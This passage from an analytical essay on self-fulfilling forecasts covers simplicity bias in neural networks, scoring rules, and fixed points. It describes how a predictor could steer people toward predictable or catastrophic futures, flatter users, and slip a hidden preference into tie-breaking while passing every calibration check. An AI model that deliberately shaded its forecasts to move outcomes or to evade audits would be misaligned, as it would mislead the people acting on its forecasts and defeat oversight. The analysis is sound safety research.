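The bank example is different, because only three forecasts are self-fulfilling. Suppose a learner considers only the two stable forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9, and gives 0.1 a prior of 0.8 because it counts as simpler. The newspaper currently announces 0.9 and covers ten banks. About nine suffer runs, which would be very unlikely if the chance were 0.1. By Griffiths and Kalish's formulas, the next learner therefore switches to 0.1 only about once in 530 rounds. With a hundred banks, the chance of a switch in any round is below one in a billion billion.

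In principle the newspaper would still announce 0.1 in 80% of rounds over a long enough time, but in practice it stays at the forecast it started with. Griffiths and Kalish call a hypothesis a "sink" if a chain that enters it never leaves. When a chain has more than one sink, where it ends depends on where it starts, so it doesn't converge to the prior. With noise-free data and two languages that never agree, each language is a sink. Two forecasts as far apart as 0.1 and 0.9 are close to being sinks.

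A network may also consider every forecast between 0 and 1. Suppose its bias is the Beta(8, 2) prior, now applied to the chance of a run, which favours the forecast of disaster. Ignoring random variation, each new forecast is (N f(p) + 8)/(N + 10), where N is the number of banks. With 990 banks, a newspaper that starts at 0.1 moves to about 0.112 and stays there. With fewer than about 87 banks, there is no stable low forecast, and the newspaper's forecast climbs to about 0.87.

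In this model, the bias determines the choice between 0.1 and 0.9 only when it is strong compared with the evidence from each round, and it then also makes the forecasts less accurate. The error is small at a forecast of 0.87, where the true probability is 0.879, but with 100 banks the newspaper's forecast would settle at about 0.27 while the true probability was about 0.22. With abundant data, the bias matters mainly when the network gives its first forecast for a case that its training never covered.

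### Why networks might favour simple functions

Griffiths and Kalish's theorem holds for any prior, so it does not explain why a neural network's prior should favour simple forecasts. The main evidence that the prior does favour them comes from untrained networks.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so a list of 128 answers fully describes the network's behavior. There are 2^128 possible lists, about 3 × 10^38, and the network could produce almost all of them. They set the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each list appeared.

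Some lists appeared repeatedly in the experiment, whereas ten billion draws would almost never produce the same list twice if every list were equally likely. The frequencies fitted a law in which the list of rank r has probability 1/(r × ln 2^128), so the most common list should appear about once in 89 draws. The researchers estimated that the probabilities of different lists span 39 orders of magnitude.

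All the lists with high probability also had low complexity. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. No algorithm can compute it in general, so the researchers estimated it with Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a sequence by finding repetition. A list of 128 noes compresses far more than a list with no pattern. Other measures of complexity, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the list, gave similar results.

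The theory behind this comes from Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, who studied what happens when somebody feeds random inputs to a fixed procedure. For many procedures, the probability P(x) of an output x obeys

P(x) ≤ 2^(−a K(x) + b),

where K(x) is the estimated complexity of x, and a and b depend on the procedure but not on x. In a neural network, the random inputs are the weights and the output is the function that the network computes. If a is 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the ceiling on a function's probability by a factor of 1,024.

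Valle Pérez and colleagues suggest that this explains why networks with far more weights than training examples still do well on new cases. Many functions fit any training set, but far more settings of the weights produce the simple ones, so training finds them more easily. Real patterns also tend to be simple, so these functions tend to predict new cases well.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this explanation by changing the strength of the bias. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and checked their answers on the other 64. 2^64 lists of answers fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance on the rest. Networks with the usual bias did much better when the pattern was simple, and the list they found most often was typically simpler than the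 true one. When the researchers weakened the bias by widening the spread of the initial weights, the networks typically reached lists more complex than the true one and made more errors on simple patterns.

The 2025 study also counts the functions at each level of complexity, which matters when forecasts tie. The number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In a network with the usual bias, each individual function becomes about half as likely with each extra bit. These effects cancel, so an untrained network is about as likely to compute a function of high complexity as one of low complexity. A simple function is therefore much more likely than any particular complex one, but not more likely than all the complex ones together. It becomes more likely than all of them together only after the training data rule out most of the complex ones.

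### How far the bound reaches

The bound sets only a maximum probability for each output, so a network will not necessarily tend to give a forecast just because it is simple. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes that many outputs have both low complexity and low probability. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, outputs far below the bound arise only from unusually simple inputs. There are few such inputs, which limits the combined probability of these outputs, but the simpler of two particular forecasts could still be the less likely one.

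Valle Pérez and colleagues also say that the argument does not prove that a given procedure has a bias, only that any bias it has will follow the bound. The evidence that networks have such a bias is experimental, and *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) still described it as a conjecture without a rigorous proof. According to *Neural Redshift* (2024), the earlier experiments with random weights covered simple layered networks, one common activation function (the rule by which each unit responds to its input) and one kind of simplicity, compressibility. *Neural Redshift* found some form of the bias in untrained networks with a wider range of architectures, though its strength varies with the design of the network.

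The result of Valle Pérez and colleagues also concerns random weights rather than trained ones. To apply it to training, they make what they call an informal assumption, that gradient descent samples nearly uniformly from the weights that fit the data. This seems plausible as a rough guide, since a search among weights will more easily find functions that occupy a larger region. But when forecasts tie, a difference of a few bits may decide between them, and a modest departure from uniform sampling could outweigh that difference.

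Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, objects to the idea of simplicity. The length of a description depends on the language, and for any finite set of hypotheses, there is a language that gives them the shortest descriptions in any chosen order. Muhlstein proves that the relative probabilities of such a set under a simplicity prior depend entirely on the choice of language, that no finite amount of data removes this dependence, and that no language is simpler than all the others in an absolute sense. A well-known theorem limits the effect of this choice, since changing the language changes every description length by at most a constant. This limit helps when the hypotheses differ by thousands of bits or when data keep arriving. Neither condition holds for two tied forecasts, because by definition no data separate them.

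A defender of the simplicity view can answer that a network's architecture and initial weights fix the language in which simplicity is measured, and that the experiments with random weights measure which functions are simple in that language. This is a fair reply, and it makes the question empirical. The experiments so far have tested lists of yes-or-no answers and image classification, and none has tested a forecaster whose readers react to its forecasts.

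### Whether truthful reporting is the simpler policy

Simplicity might still help at an earlier stage, by determining what kind of predictor a network becomes. Rubi and Johannes argue that training on historical records is more likely to produce a truthful reporter than a score maximiser. Both must estimate the probability of the event. The truthful reporter then states its estimate, while the score maximiser needs further steps to work out which report would score best. These extra steps never change the answer on historical records, so a bias towards simplicity should remove them.

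If a maximiser takes ten more bits to describe than the truthful reporter, a simplicity prior would give it about a thousandth of the reporter's weight at the start, and the records would never offset that disadvantage.

The argument has force against a maximiser that adds a search to a finished estimate, but it is weaker when forecasts affect outcomes. The truthful reporter then has no finished estimate to state, because its estimate depends on what it announces. It must search for a p with f(p) = p, while a maximiser must search for the p with the highest S(p, f(p)). Both searches need a model of the readers, and it is hard to say which takes longer to describe. The maximiser's search is even simpler in one respect, because its target usually singles out one forecast, while the truthful reporter needs an extra instruction for choosing when several fit.

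The policy that ignores the network's own influence is simpler than either, since it doesn't have to search for a self-fulfilling forecast. If simplicity decides which policy the network learns, it may well learn this one. It would then never have to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts, but its forecasts would go wrong as soon as people acted on them.

The experiments with random weights do not clearly support the argument either, because they measure how complex a network's answers are, not how long its computation is. At a hundred banks like the example's, a score maximiser announces every time that a run is certain, while a truthful reporter might announce a probability of 0.1 at some and 0.9 at others. A list of a hundred identical answers is easier to compress than a mixture. On the measure that Valle Pérez and colleagues used, the maximiser could therefore be the simpler function,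 although it may take more steps to run.

### Choosing between 80% and 30%

Suppose the network has nonetheless become a truthful reporter that takes its readers into account. In an example from Rubi and Johannes, forecasts of 80% and 30% are both self-fulfilling. The 80% forecast has the better quadratic score (0.68 against 0.58) and the better logarithmic score (−0.50 against −0.61). The truthful reporter ignores this difference, so it needs what Rubi and Johannes call "another tiebreaker", but they do not propose one. If simplicity bias made the network truthful, perhaps it could also determine which forecast the network gives.

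The most literal version compares the simplicity of the two numbers, 80% and 30%. As fractions they are 4/5 and 3/10, and the first is shorter. As decimals, 0.8 and 0.3 are equally long. Networks usually compute log-odds, which are about 1.39 for 80% and −0.85 for 30%. The second is closer to zero, so a network can reach it with smaller weights. Three reasonable notations give three different results, which is a small example of Muhlstein's objection. The differences are also a bit or two at most, so even the right notation would produce only a slight preference. And if the question asked for the chance that the event does not happen, the forecasts would be 20% and 70%, and the fractions to compare would be 1/5 and 7/10.

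A simplicity bias could instead apply to the rule the network uses to choose. "Give the highest self-fulfilling forecast" and "give the lowest" differ by one word, and neither is obviously simpler. But simplicity does seem to favour having some rule. Suppose a network faces a hundred questions with two self-fulfilling forecasts each. A single rule takes a few bits to describe, while a list of separate arbitrary choices takes about a hundred. A simplicity bias therefore gives any particular list far less weight than the rule.

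Even this conclusion is uncertain. There are 2^100 such lists, each with about 1/2^100 of the rule's weight, so together they can weigh about as much as the rule. Mingard and colleagues found this cancellation in their small networks. Whether a network treats its hundred ties alike probably depends on how similarly it represents the questions and on whether the training data have already made it handle such questions together.

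Simplicity most plausibly affects the choice by favoring the reuse of what training has already built. A trained network already has an estimate for when nobody announces a forecast. A short extension is to start an internal search from that estimate and correct it repeatedly for the readers' reaction, which requires no new target or list of candidates. If the ordinary estimate was 35%, and readers who heard 35% would lower the chance a little, the network ends at 30%. If it was 70%, and readers would raise the chance, it ends at 80%.

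Here simplicity determines which procedure the network uses, and the facts of the case then determine the forecast. The outcome is the one that repeated retraining would give from the same start, so a bias towards simple procedures can leave the network behaving just as the arbitrary view describes. If it announced 80% on one question and 30% on another, an observer could not attribute either answer to the simplicity of the number, and the network would have no general lean towards either number.

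Simplicity bias may also affect the choice of forecast in less sensible ways. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* (2025) lists shortcut learning as one of the bias's side effects, in which a network relies on an easy cue that happened to go with the right answer in training. Suppose that most banks from one region in the newspaper's records failed, for reasons unrelated to depositors' reactions to forecasts. A network that had learned to use the region as a cue would start with a high estimate of failure for any bank there, and retraining could then make the cue look sound, as it does with other errors in the records.

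## Whether the choice favours simple or extreme states of the world

Simplicity bias acts on what a network computes, but some writers on AI safety make a bolder claim about the future it forecasts. They worry that a forecaster able to bring about several futures would tend towards uniform, stable or even catastrophic ones, because those are the easiest to forecast. In the example of the newspaper and the bank, such a forecaster would lean towards the accurate forecast that left the least doubt about what happens next.

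### The argument that predictable worlds score best

Hubinger and colleagues consider a predictor that looks for a forecast that stays true once people have heard it. They argue that even if it aims only at accuracy on the current question, it has an incentive to pick a forecast that is both stable and likely, meaning that many separate causes would lead to the predicted outcome. Such a predictor would push towards highly stable worlds, which are not generally good. Their example is that dead humans are easier to predict than living ones. Rubi and Johannes similarly worry that, because life is fairly chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be those in which everyone is dead or under the control of a hostile superintelligence.

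Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible that some predictors would maximise their accuracy, but they do not assume that all would. They add that maximising some other, unknown quantity seems even more dangerous. They mostly consider a predictor that chooses each forecast for that forecast's accuracy and does not use early forecasts to make later ones easier. Any harm from such a predictor would come from its effort to get a single answer right, not from trying to turn the world into a supercomputer for making better predictions.

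The incentive to favour predictable outcomes is small on a single yes-or-no question. An honest forecast of 0.9 earns an expected quadratic score of 0.82, and a perfectly predictable event would earn 1. The incentive grows with the amount of detail in the forecast. If a network forecasts a thousand yes-or-no details of the coming year with 90% confidence in each, its expected logarithmic score is about −325. In a duller world where each detail is 99% predictable, the expected score is about −56.

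A disastrous year can be easier to forecast than a normal one, even though disasters are hard to date. If the network has no idea on which day the dull period will begin, it loses about 5.9 points, the natural logarithm of 365. It gains well over a hundred points from the dull period, even if that period covers only half the year.

The requirement that the outcome be likely limits the argument more. A forecaster influences events only through what people do with its forecast, so announcing a lifeless year would score well only if the announcement made one nearly certain. A newspaper's forecast about a bank could not have that effect, so the worry applies mainly to a forecaster whose answers people follow in detail, such as one that describes future machines that engineers then build.

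### What "simple" describes

The evidence that networks favour simple functions does not by itself establish this argument. "Simple" can describe the function the network computes, the forecast it outputs, or the state of the world that the forecast describes, and simplicity in one of these does not guarantee simplicity in the next.

A simple function guarantees a simple output only if its input is also simple. A programmer could write the function "repeat last year's figures" in one line, but if the input is last year's accounts for ten thousand banks, the output is just as long and irregular. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest description of an output is at most as long as the shortest descriptions of the function and the input together, plus a constant. A large forecaster usually works from long, irregular records, so its forecasts may be complex even if the function it computes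 is simple. A complex function can also have a simple output, as when an elaborate model of the economy outputs the single word "yes".

A short forecast also need not describe a simple world. "Nothing much changes" is very short, but the world it describes contains billions of people and everything they are doing. The forecast can be short because readers already know most of that world and need to hear only what will differ. Without that knowledge, they would need an enormously long description. An ordinary day takes fewer words to forecast than a sudden catastrophe, because the forecaster must say what the catastrophe changes. A network that favoured short forecasts would therefore lean towards the status quo.

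Training also compares a forecast with a record of the world rather than the world itself. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a thief who steals a diamond and puts a screen in front of the security camera. A model that predicts the footage need not distinguish this from a case where the diamond stays in its vault. Likewise, a forecaster that benefited from predictable footage would benefit as much from a covered lens as from a lifeless room, and covering a lens is much easier. This weakens the link between high scores and catastrophe but doesn't remove it because, as Hubinger and colleagues note, any part of the world could end up influencing the camera. For example, people could uncover the lens, so it would stay covered more reliably if nobody were around.

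A simple world is not always predictable. "One half each time" is a short forecast of a thousand fair coin tosses, but under the usual scoring rules no honest forecast of a thousand yes-or-no events has a lower expected score. *Predictors as Agents* gives three reasons why a predictor might score better on one self-fulfilling forecast than on another. The outcomes may differ in how much they depend on chance, in how far the predictor can infer them from what it already knows, or in how much calculation they require. Only the first depends on the world alone, while the other two also depend on the predictor. For instance, the key and the text fully determine an encrypted message, but it looks like noise to a forecaster without the key.

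### The pull of the score towards extremes

The scoring rule gives a reason, independent of simplicity, to expect extreme forecasts. Because the honest score G(p) is strictly convex, a fixed point between two others always scores worse than the better of them. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that when a yes-or-no question has several fixed points, the best-scoring one is always the highest or the lowest.

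The scoring rule can affect which extreme forecast scores highest. A one-point bonus for runs, like the one described earlier, makes 0.9 score higher than 0.1, but no strictly proper rule could make 0.6 score highest.

However, "highest" and "lowest" are relative to the other fixed points. If the accurate forecasts were 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the score would favour 0.4 or 0.6, and neither describes a dramatic future. An extreme probability can also describe an ordinary outcome. Suppose a sounder bank had fixed points at 0.01, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the quadratic rule, 0.01 would score about 0.98 and 0.9 would score 0.82, so a predictor that picked the best-scoring fixed point would keep the bank open. Most disasters that people ask about are rare, and where a calm forecast leaves the disaster very unlikely, the score favours that forecast.

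With more than two outcomes, each forecast is a list of probabilities, and the best-scoring self-fulfilling forecasts are among the corners of the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Which corner scores best, and so which future counts as most predictable, may depend on the scoring rule. Suppose a bank can stay independent, be bought by a rival, or fail, and two forecasts are self-fulfilling, (0.80, 0.20, 0) and (0.83, 0.085, 0.085). The second scores higher under the quadratic rule, with 0.703 against 0.680, but the first scores higher under the logarithmic rule, with −0.500 against −0.574.

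### When the best report is not self-fulfilling

A score maximiser need not choose a fixed point at all. If g(p) is the slope of G, the expected score of announcing p is

S(p, f(p)) = G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p),

and the slope of this expression is

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p).

The first term pushes the forecast towards accuracy and is zero at a fixed point. The second rewards moving the outcome. It is zero only if readers do not react to a small change in the forecast, or if G is flat there, as it is at one half under the quadratic rule. At any other fixed point between 0 and 1, some small departure from honesty raises the score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a smooth reaction function picked at random under mild conditions, the best report is almost surely not a fixed point between 0 and 1.

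At the bank's upper fixed point, 0.9, the reward for moving the outcome has a slope of 1.6 × 0.64, or about 1.02, which pushes the report up. At 0.1 the slope is −1.6 × 0.40, or −0.64, which pushes the report down. The table shows where the report ends up in each case under the two common rules, with the honest reports for comparison.

| Report | True probability of a run | Expected quadratic score | Expected logarithmic score |
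|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (best low report, quadratic) | 0.082 | 0.844 | −0.316 |
| 0.055 (best low report, logarithmic) | 0.086 | 0.841 | −0.301 |
| 0.1 (honest) | 0.100 | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 0.9 (honest) | 0.900 | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 0.973 (best report, logarithmic) | 0.937 | 0.880 | −0.252 |
| 1 (best report, quadratic) | 0.946 | 0.892 | −∞ |

Under the quadratic rule, a score maximiser still forecasts a run with 100% probability. Under the logarithmic rule it stops at about 97%, because a forecast of 100% brings an infinite penalty if the run doesn't happen. The two honest forecasts score the same, but the maximiser clearly favours the run because readers react differently at the two ends of the scale. The most alarming forecast leaves a 5.4% chance of no run, while no forecast cuts the chance of a run below about 8%.

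When readers follow the forecast, as depositors do, both the forecast and the probability of the event move away from 50%. When readers act against the forecast, the two move in opposite directions. Suppose a road has a 96% chance of a jam if the forecaster announces 0%, and each ten points added to the forecast cut that chance by two points because drivers avoid the road. The only fixed point is 80%. The best forecast under the quadratic rule is about 76%, which brings more drivers out and raises the chance of a jam to about 81%. The forecast is then more moderate than at the fixed point, but the traffic is more predictable, so an observer who looked only at the forecasts would see no pull towards extremes.

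Maximising the score can favour an extreme forecast even when no fixed point is nearby. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a reaction function whose only fixed point is 0.8. With their illustrative parameters, the true probability is 0.024 when the forecast is 0 and rises almost point for point with the forecast, up to a limit of 0.8. An honest forecaster would announce 0.8 and get an expected quadratic score of 0.68. A score maximiser would announce 0, making the true probability 0.024 and the expected score 0.952.

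The less a forecast influences the outcome, the smaller the possible error. Under the quadratic rule, the gap between the best report and the true probability is at most the steepest slope of f times the report's distance from one half. If each extra point on the forecast leads readers to raise the chance of an event by at most half a point, a maximiser's report of 90% could be wrong by up to 20 points. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random linear reaction functions for questions with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the best report's probabilities and the true ones was 0.10, and in a quarter of cases it was below about 0.04. These were toy cases, so they show how large such errors can be, but not how common they would be among real readers.

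### A game in which universal defection always comes true

Forecasts can produce a uniform, bad state without any reward for predictability. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a model of groups whose members can cooperate, at some personal sacrifice, to prevent a shared loss. If too few cooperate, everyone in the group risks losing what they have. A central predictor announces what each person will do, and the people who trust it choose their best response to its forecasts.

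In this model, a person cooperates only if the group needs exactly one more contribution and the cost is less than the expected loss. Suppose a group of three needs two cooperators. If the predictor names two people who will cooperate, each of them does so because the group would fail without them, and the third can safely defect. The forecast comes true and the group succeeds. A forecast that nobody will cooperate also comes true, because nobody can reach two alone. Góis and colleagues show that universal defection is self-fulfilling whenever every group needs more than one cooperator. Both forecasts are perfectly accurate, so maximising accuracy does not favour either.

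Repeated retraining nevertheless almost always ends in defection. In a group of ten that needs five cooperators, a first forecast of seven makes everyone defect, because each person expects at least six others to cooperate and decides the group doesn't need them. The next forecast is then zero. A first forecast of three also makes everyone defect, because no single contribution would be enough. If the first forecast is four, each of the other six thinks their own contribution is decisive. Those six cooperate while the original four defect, so the next forecast is six, and then everyone defects. Only a forecast of exactly five sustains cooperation. If every number from zero to ten is equally likely at first, the group fails with probability 10/11. With a hundred people who need fifty cooperators, the probability is 100/101. Góis and colleagues prove that the chance of universal defection approaches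 1 as the population grows.

A similar pattern appeared in simulated networks where a few people have many connections and each person's group consists of their neighbours. In networks of twenty people whose trust in predictions depended on past accuracy, neural networks trained to predict behaviour accurately led to very low cooperation unless the threshold was very low.

These results show that accurate forecasting can settle on the most uniform state available, but not because that state is more predictable. Forecasts that lead to success score the same as those that lead to failure. Forecasting usually ends at defection because almost every starting forecast leads there, which fits the view that the choice is arbitrary. How many starting forecasts lead there depends on the model's assumption that one cooperator more than necessary makes everyone drop out. Few real groups would behave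 exactly this way. People who cooperate out of habit, or to be on the safe side, would keep many groups above the threshold.

One experiment by Góis and colleagues does show an inductive bias towards uniform forecasts. They compared several kinds of neural network, including a graph neural network, which computes each person's forecast from that person's connections. On its own, such a network gives the same forecast to two people with the same information and position, although the group may need one to cooperate and the other to defect. It failed to promote cooperation even when the researchers trained it to raise welfare. If the ten people above are all alike to the network, it can forecast that all ten will cooperate, but then each sees more help than the group needs and defects, so the only accurate forecast it can give is that all ten will defect.

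A more flexible network could predict that five particular people out of ten will cooperate. There are 252 such groups, so specifying one takes about eight bits more than "nobody cooperates". A simplicity prior would give each successful arrangement about 1/256 of the weight of "nobody cooperates", but all 252 together would weigh nearly as much. The same cancellation occurs between simple and complex functions.

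### Whether people would act on a forecast that looks bad

One objection to the predictable-worlds argument is that people usually will not act on a forecast if they would regret doing so. This objection is strongest when the person who reads the forecast also controls the outcome. For example, a manager who hears that her new product will fail can cancel it, and then the predicted failure never happens.

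But a forecast only has to look good to pass this test. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this gives the predictor an incentive to search for predictable futures that seem good to readers, and that people are poor judges of complex states in the far future. Suppose a hundred forecasts would be self-fulfilling if people went along with them, and ten of these describe disasters. Readers recognise nine of the ten and refuse to go along, which leaves ninety-one. A predictor choosing among these at random would pick the remaining disaster about 1% of the time. If that disaster were the most predictable of the ninety-one futures, a predictor that picked the best-scoring forecast would choose it every time.

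The reply also fails when no single reader controls the outcome, as in the sell-offs and bank runs already described. Suppose withdrawing early costs a depositor £12 in penalties, while staying costs her £40 if a run happens and nothing otherwise. She should withdraw whenever the chance of a run is above 30%. If the newspaper announces a 90% chance, staying would cost her £36 on average, so she withdraws. The others do the same, although they would all have kept their £12 if everyone had ignored the newspaper. Members of a group in the cooperation game are in a similar position, since no one can save the group alone.

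Still, bank runs and sell-offs differ from human extinction, because a seller gains by acting on the bad news, whereas nobody gains by going along with a forecast that everyone will die. Governments would also have strong reasons to intervene. For a catastrophe that people can see coming to be self-fulfilling, they would have to be unable to stop it, or each would have to find it worthwhile to do something that made it more likely. Such cases are possible, but the sell-off example alone does not show that a search for predictable futures would find many of them.

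### What is left for a truthful reporter

A truthful reporter announces only fixed points and does not compare their scores, so the prospect of a better score gives it no reason to favour the highest or lowest fixed point or to leave the fixed points. Ordinary training on observed outcomes does not create a pull towards the highest or lowest fixed point either, as the correction to *Predictors as Agents* concedes.

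A truthful reporter may still seem to favour extremes. If f rises and crosses the diagonal cleanly each time, the fixed points alternately attract and repel nearby forecasts under repeated retraining, and the lowest and highest both attract. With three fixed points, as in the bank example, retraining moves forecasts away from the middle one. With five, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the middle one attracts. Every starting forecast between 0.3 and 0.7, a range covering 40% of the scale, then leads to 0.5. A predictor that picked the best-scoring fixed point would never choose 0.5, which scores lowest of the five. Cases with a stable middle fixed point could therefore help to separate the two kinds of predictor, which the bank example could not do.

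A truthful reporter can also bring about a bad state when no other forecast would be accurate. Góis and colleagues give an example with three people in a line, where each person's group consists of themselves and their neighbours, and two-thirds of a group must cooperate. Each end person's group has two members and needs both to cooperate, while the middle person's group has three and needs only two. If both end people are going to cooperate, the middle person can defect without their own group failing, but the end groups then fail. Universal defection is the only self-fulfilling forecast, so a truthful reporter with completely trusting readers would have to announce it. If people trusted the reporter more after each accurate forecast, they would come to trust it almost completely.

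A truthful reporter could still have a real preference for predictable states if it used later questions to break ties. Rubi and Johannes describe an oracle that normally treats each question separately but considers the effect on its other predictions when two forecasts are otherwise equal. At the bank, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 tie this month. Suppose a run closes the bank for good, so that a forecast of "no run" next month is certain to be right and scores 1, while an honest forecast for an open bank again has an expected score of 0.82. Next month's expected score is then about 0.98 after a forecast of 0.9 and about 0.84 after a forecast of 0.1. The oracle would announce 0.9 because closed banks are easier to predict. Rubi and Johannes think such an oracle is unlikely, and its forecast for a single bank would not distinguish it from an oracle that reached 0.9 by accident.

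## The view that the choice is a hidden preference

An oracle that announced 0.9 because closed banks are easier to predict would be choosing an accurate forecast for its effects. Some writers suspect that networks could do this much more widely, favouring certain outcomes whenever any of several forecasts would come true if announced, even though each forecast would still be honest.

### The rule for choosing as a lever

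Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that when several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, a capable forecaster could learn to bend whatever rule it uses to choose among them towards outcomes it favours. Heitzig does not object to forecasts influencing people, since people consult a forecaster to learn something and act on it.

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. A bleak forecast discourages everyone, and a confident one brings in work and money. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are all self-fulfilling, although 0.8 is unstable, like 0.6 in the bank example. Without a forecast, the chance of success would be 0.4. The founder asked only how likely success was, so her question gives the oracle no basis for choosing which of these futures to bring about.

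The argument shows that the oracle has an opportunity to steer outcomes, but not that training would teach it to. Training on records that predate the network's forecasts cannot reward a preference for failed startups, so that preference would have to come from somewhere else. Heitzig mentions one possible source, a preference for worlds that are easier to predict.

A hidden preference could also come from training on people's reactions. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, a research organisation that wants to build AI systems that only predict, argues that developers train today's assistants to please, and that this makes the assistants' outputs depend on their consequences. A network that had learned to please users before being used as a forecaster might well give founders a forecast of 0.9.

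### Preference as an ordering

LawZero says a system "cares" about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences influence the outputs in some way. By that standard, almost any truthful forecaster that accounts for how its readers will react would care, because it has to work out what each forecast would cause before it can find an accurate one. So "preference" should mean something narrower than "care" does here.

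Economists describe a preference as a ranking of the available options from best to worst. On this view, a network with a hidden preference would put accuracy first and use its ranking of outcomes only to settle ties. It would find every p with f(p) = p and announce the one that ranks highest. The founder's oracle might rank success above failure and announce 0.9. It would still announce a 0.3 chance of rain if that were the only accurate forecast, even if it ranked sunshine highest.

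Choice theory offers a way to check whether a rule follows any ordering. The rule fails the test if it picks A over B from one set of options and B over A from another. Suppose it picks A when only A and B are available, but B when C is also available. No ordering fits both choices, because the first requires A to rank above B and the second requires B to rank above A.

If a rule picks exactly one option from every finite set, and its pick never changes when other options are removed, then it follows a ranking. A beats B if the rule picks A when only those two are available. If A beats B and B beats C, the rule can't pick B from all three, because it would then pick B over A when C was removed. It can't pick C either, because it would then pick C over B when A was removed. So it picks A, and it must still pick A when B is removed, which means A beats C. The pairwise results therefore form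 a single ranking, and the rule always picks the highest-ranked option available.

### Whether starting points and simplicity pass the test

When the starting point of retraining determines the forecast, the choice usually doesn't behave like a preference. Suppose repeated retraining starts at 0.5. At the newspaper's bank, where the self-fulfilling forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, it ends at 0.1. If depositors were more nervous, so that the unstable forecast was 0.4 instead of 0.6 and the other two were unchanged, retraining would climb from 0.5 to 0.9. No single ranking of the forecasts gives both results, because 0.1 and 0.9 are available each time. The choice between them changes only because the unstable forecast moved, and retraining would not have reached that forecast in either case.

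Some search procedures inside a network would pass this test. If a network tries candidates upwards from 0 and announces the first accurate one, it always gives the lowest self-fulfilling forecast, so its choices follow an ordering that ranks lower numbers higher. But that ordering is over numbers, and a worrying preference would be over events. If the newspaper asked for the chance that the bank survives, the self-fulfilling answers would be 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The same search would announce 0.1 and make a run likely, whereas under the usual wording it makes a run unlikely. A network that favoured calm would announce a 0.1 chance of a run or a 0.9 chance of survival, depending on the question. Asking the question both ways can therefore distinguish a preference for certain outcomes from a habit of searching in a certain order.

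Whether a simplicity bias counts as a hidden preference depends on what it acts on. If the network picks the forecast with the shortest description in some fixed language, the description lengths rank the forecasts. Picking at random in proportion to each forecast's weight is similar, because adding a forecast doesn't change the relative odds of the others. For example, the network chooses between two forecasts with weights of 4 and 1 by picking the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. Adding a third with a weight of 5 cuts these to 40% and 10%, but the ratio is still four to one.

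But a simplicity bias might apply to the rule for choosing a forecast, and a short rule can fail the test. "Take the middle one" is about as short as "take the highest", but it picks 0.6 over 0.9 when the third forecast is 0.1, and 0.9 over 0.6 when the third is 0.95.

Failing the test is therefore good evidence against a preference, though passing it is only weak evidence for one. But any pattern of choices fits some ordering if the ordering may differ from case to case. When retraining moves the forecasts for two similar banks to 0.1 and 0.9 because one started slightly higher, someone determined to find a preference could say that the network prefers the second bank to fail. The test is informative only if the person applying it decides in advance which features of a case the ordering may depend on.

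### Why accuracy checks cannot find it

Forecasters are usually checked for calibration, which means that events they give a 90% chance happen 90% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose the newspaper's network announces a 90% chance of collapse for every bank whose collapse would help one particular rival, and a 10% chance for all the others. Nine in ten of the first group fail and one in ten of the others do, so the network is calibrated. It is still calibrated within groups of banks sorted by size or region. Even an auditor who suspected the rival and checked only the banks whose collapse would help it would find that the forecasts matched what happened.

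Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows in a general setting that a forecaster that makes its own forecasts come true can pass every test in a large family. Each test is meant to distinguish real outcomes from ones drawn at random using the forecast probability, given the facts of the case and the forecast. Perdomo observes that someone who saw only the data might conclude that the forecaster was very good and had no influence. He also proves that learning algorithms can find such forecasters efficiently, provided they may randomise, even when readers' reactions jump at some threshold.

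Forecasts can pass the tests and still be poor. In Perdomo's example, the true probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster that switches at random between 0.5 and a very slightly higher number passes every test that varies smoothly with the forecast, to within any margin one chooses. Its average squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible here. Always forecasting 0, or always forecasting 1, would give an error of 0.01.

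Readers cannot identify the better alternatives from the records because nobody announced them. Heitzig lists as an open problem that only the report the oracle makes can be compared with an outcome.

### A tilt across a thousand ties

A preference could show up in the forecasts taken together. Suppose a network settles 1,000 independent ties, each between an outcome that benefits some company and one that does not. If the choices were random, with even odds, about 500 would go the company's way, with a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16. A network that chose the company's outcome 55% of the time would favour it about 550 times. That is about three standard deviations above 500, and a fair coin would give a result at least that high only about once in 1,100 attempts. An auditor who checked the forecasts one at a time would still find nothing wrong, because each one came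 true.

The tilt can matter long before anyone could detect it. If the ties were all like the bank's, 50 extra forecasts of 0.9 in place of 0.1 would cause about 40 extra runs. But over only 100 ties, a 55/45 tilt would give an expected count of 55 instead of 50, a difference of one standard deviation, which is too small to establish a tilt. A 51/49 tilt would take about 22,500 ties to differ from an even split by three standard deviations.

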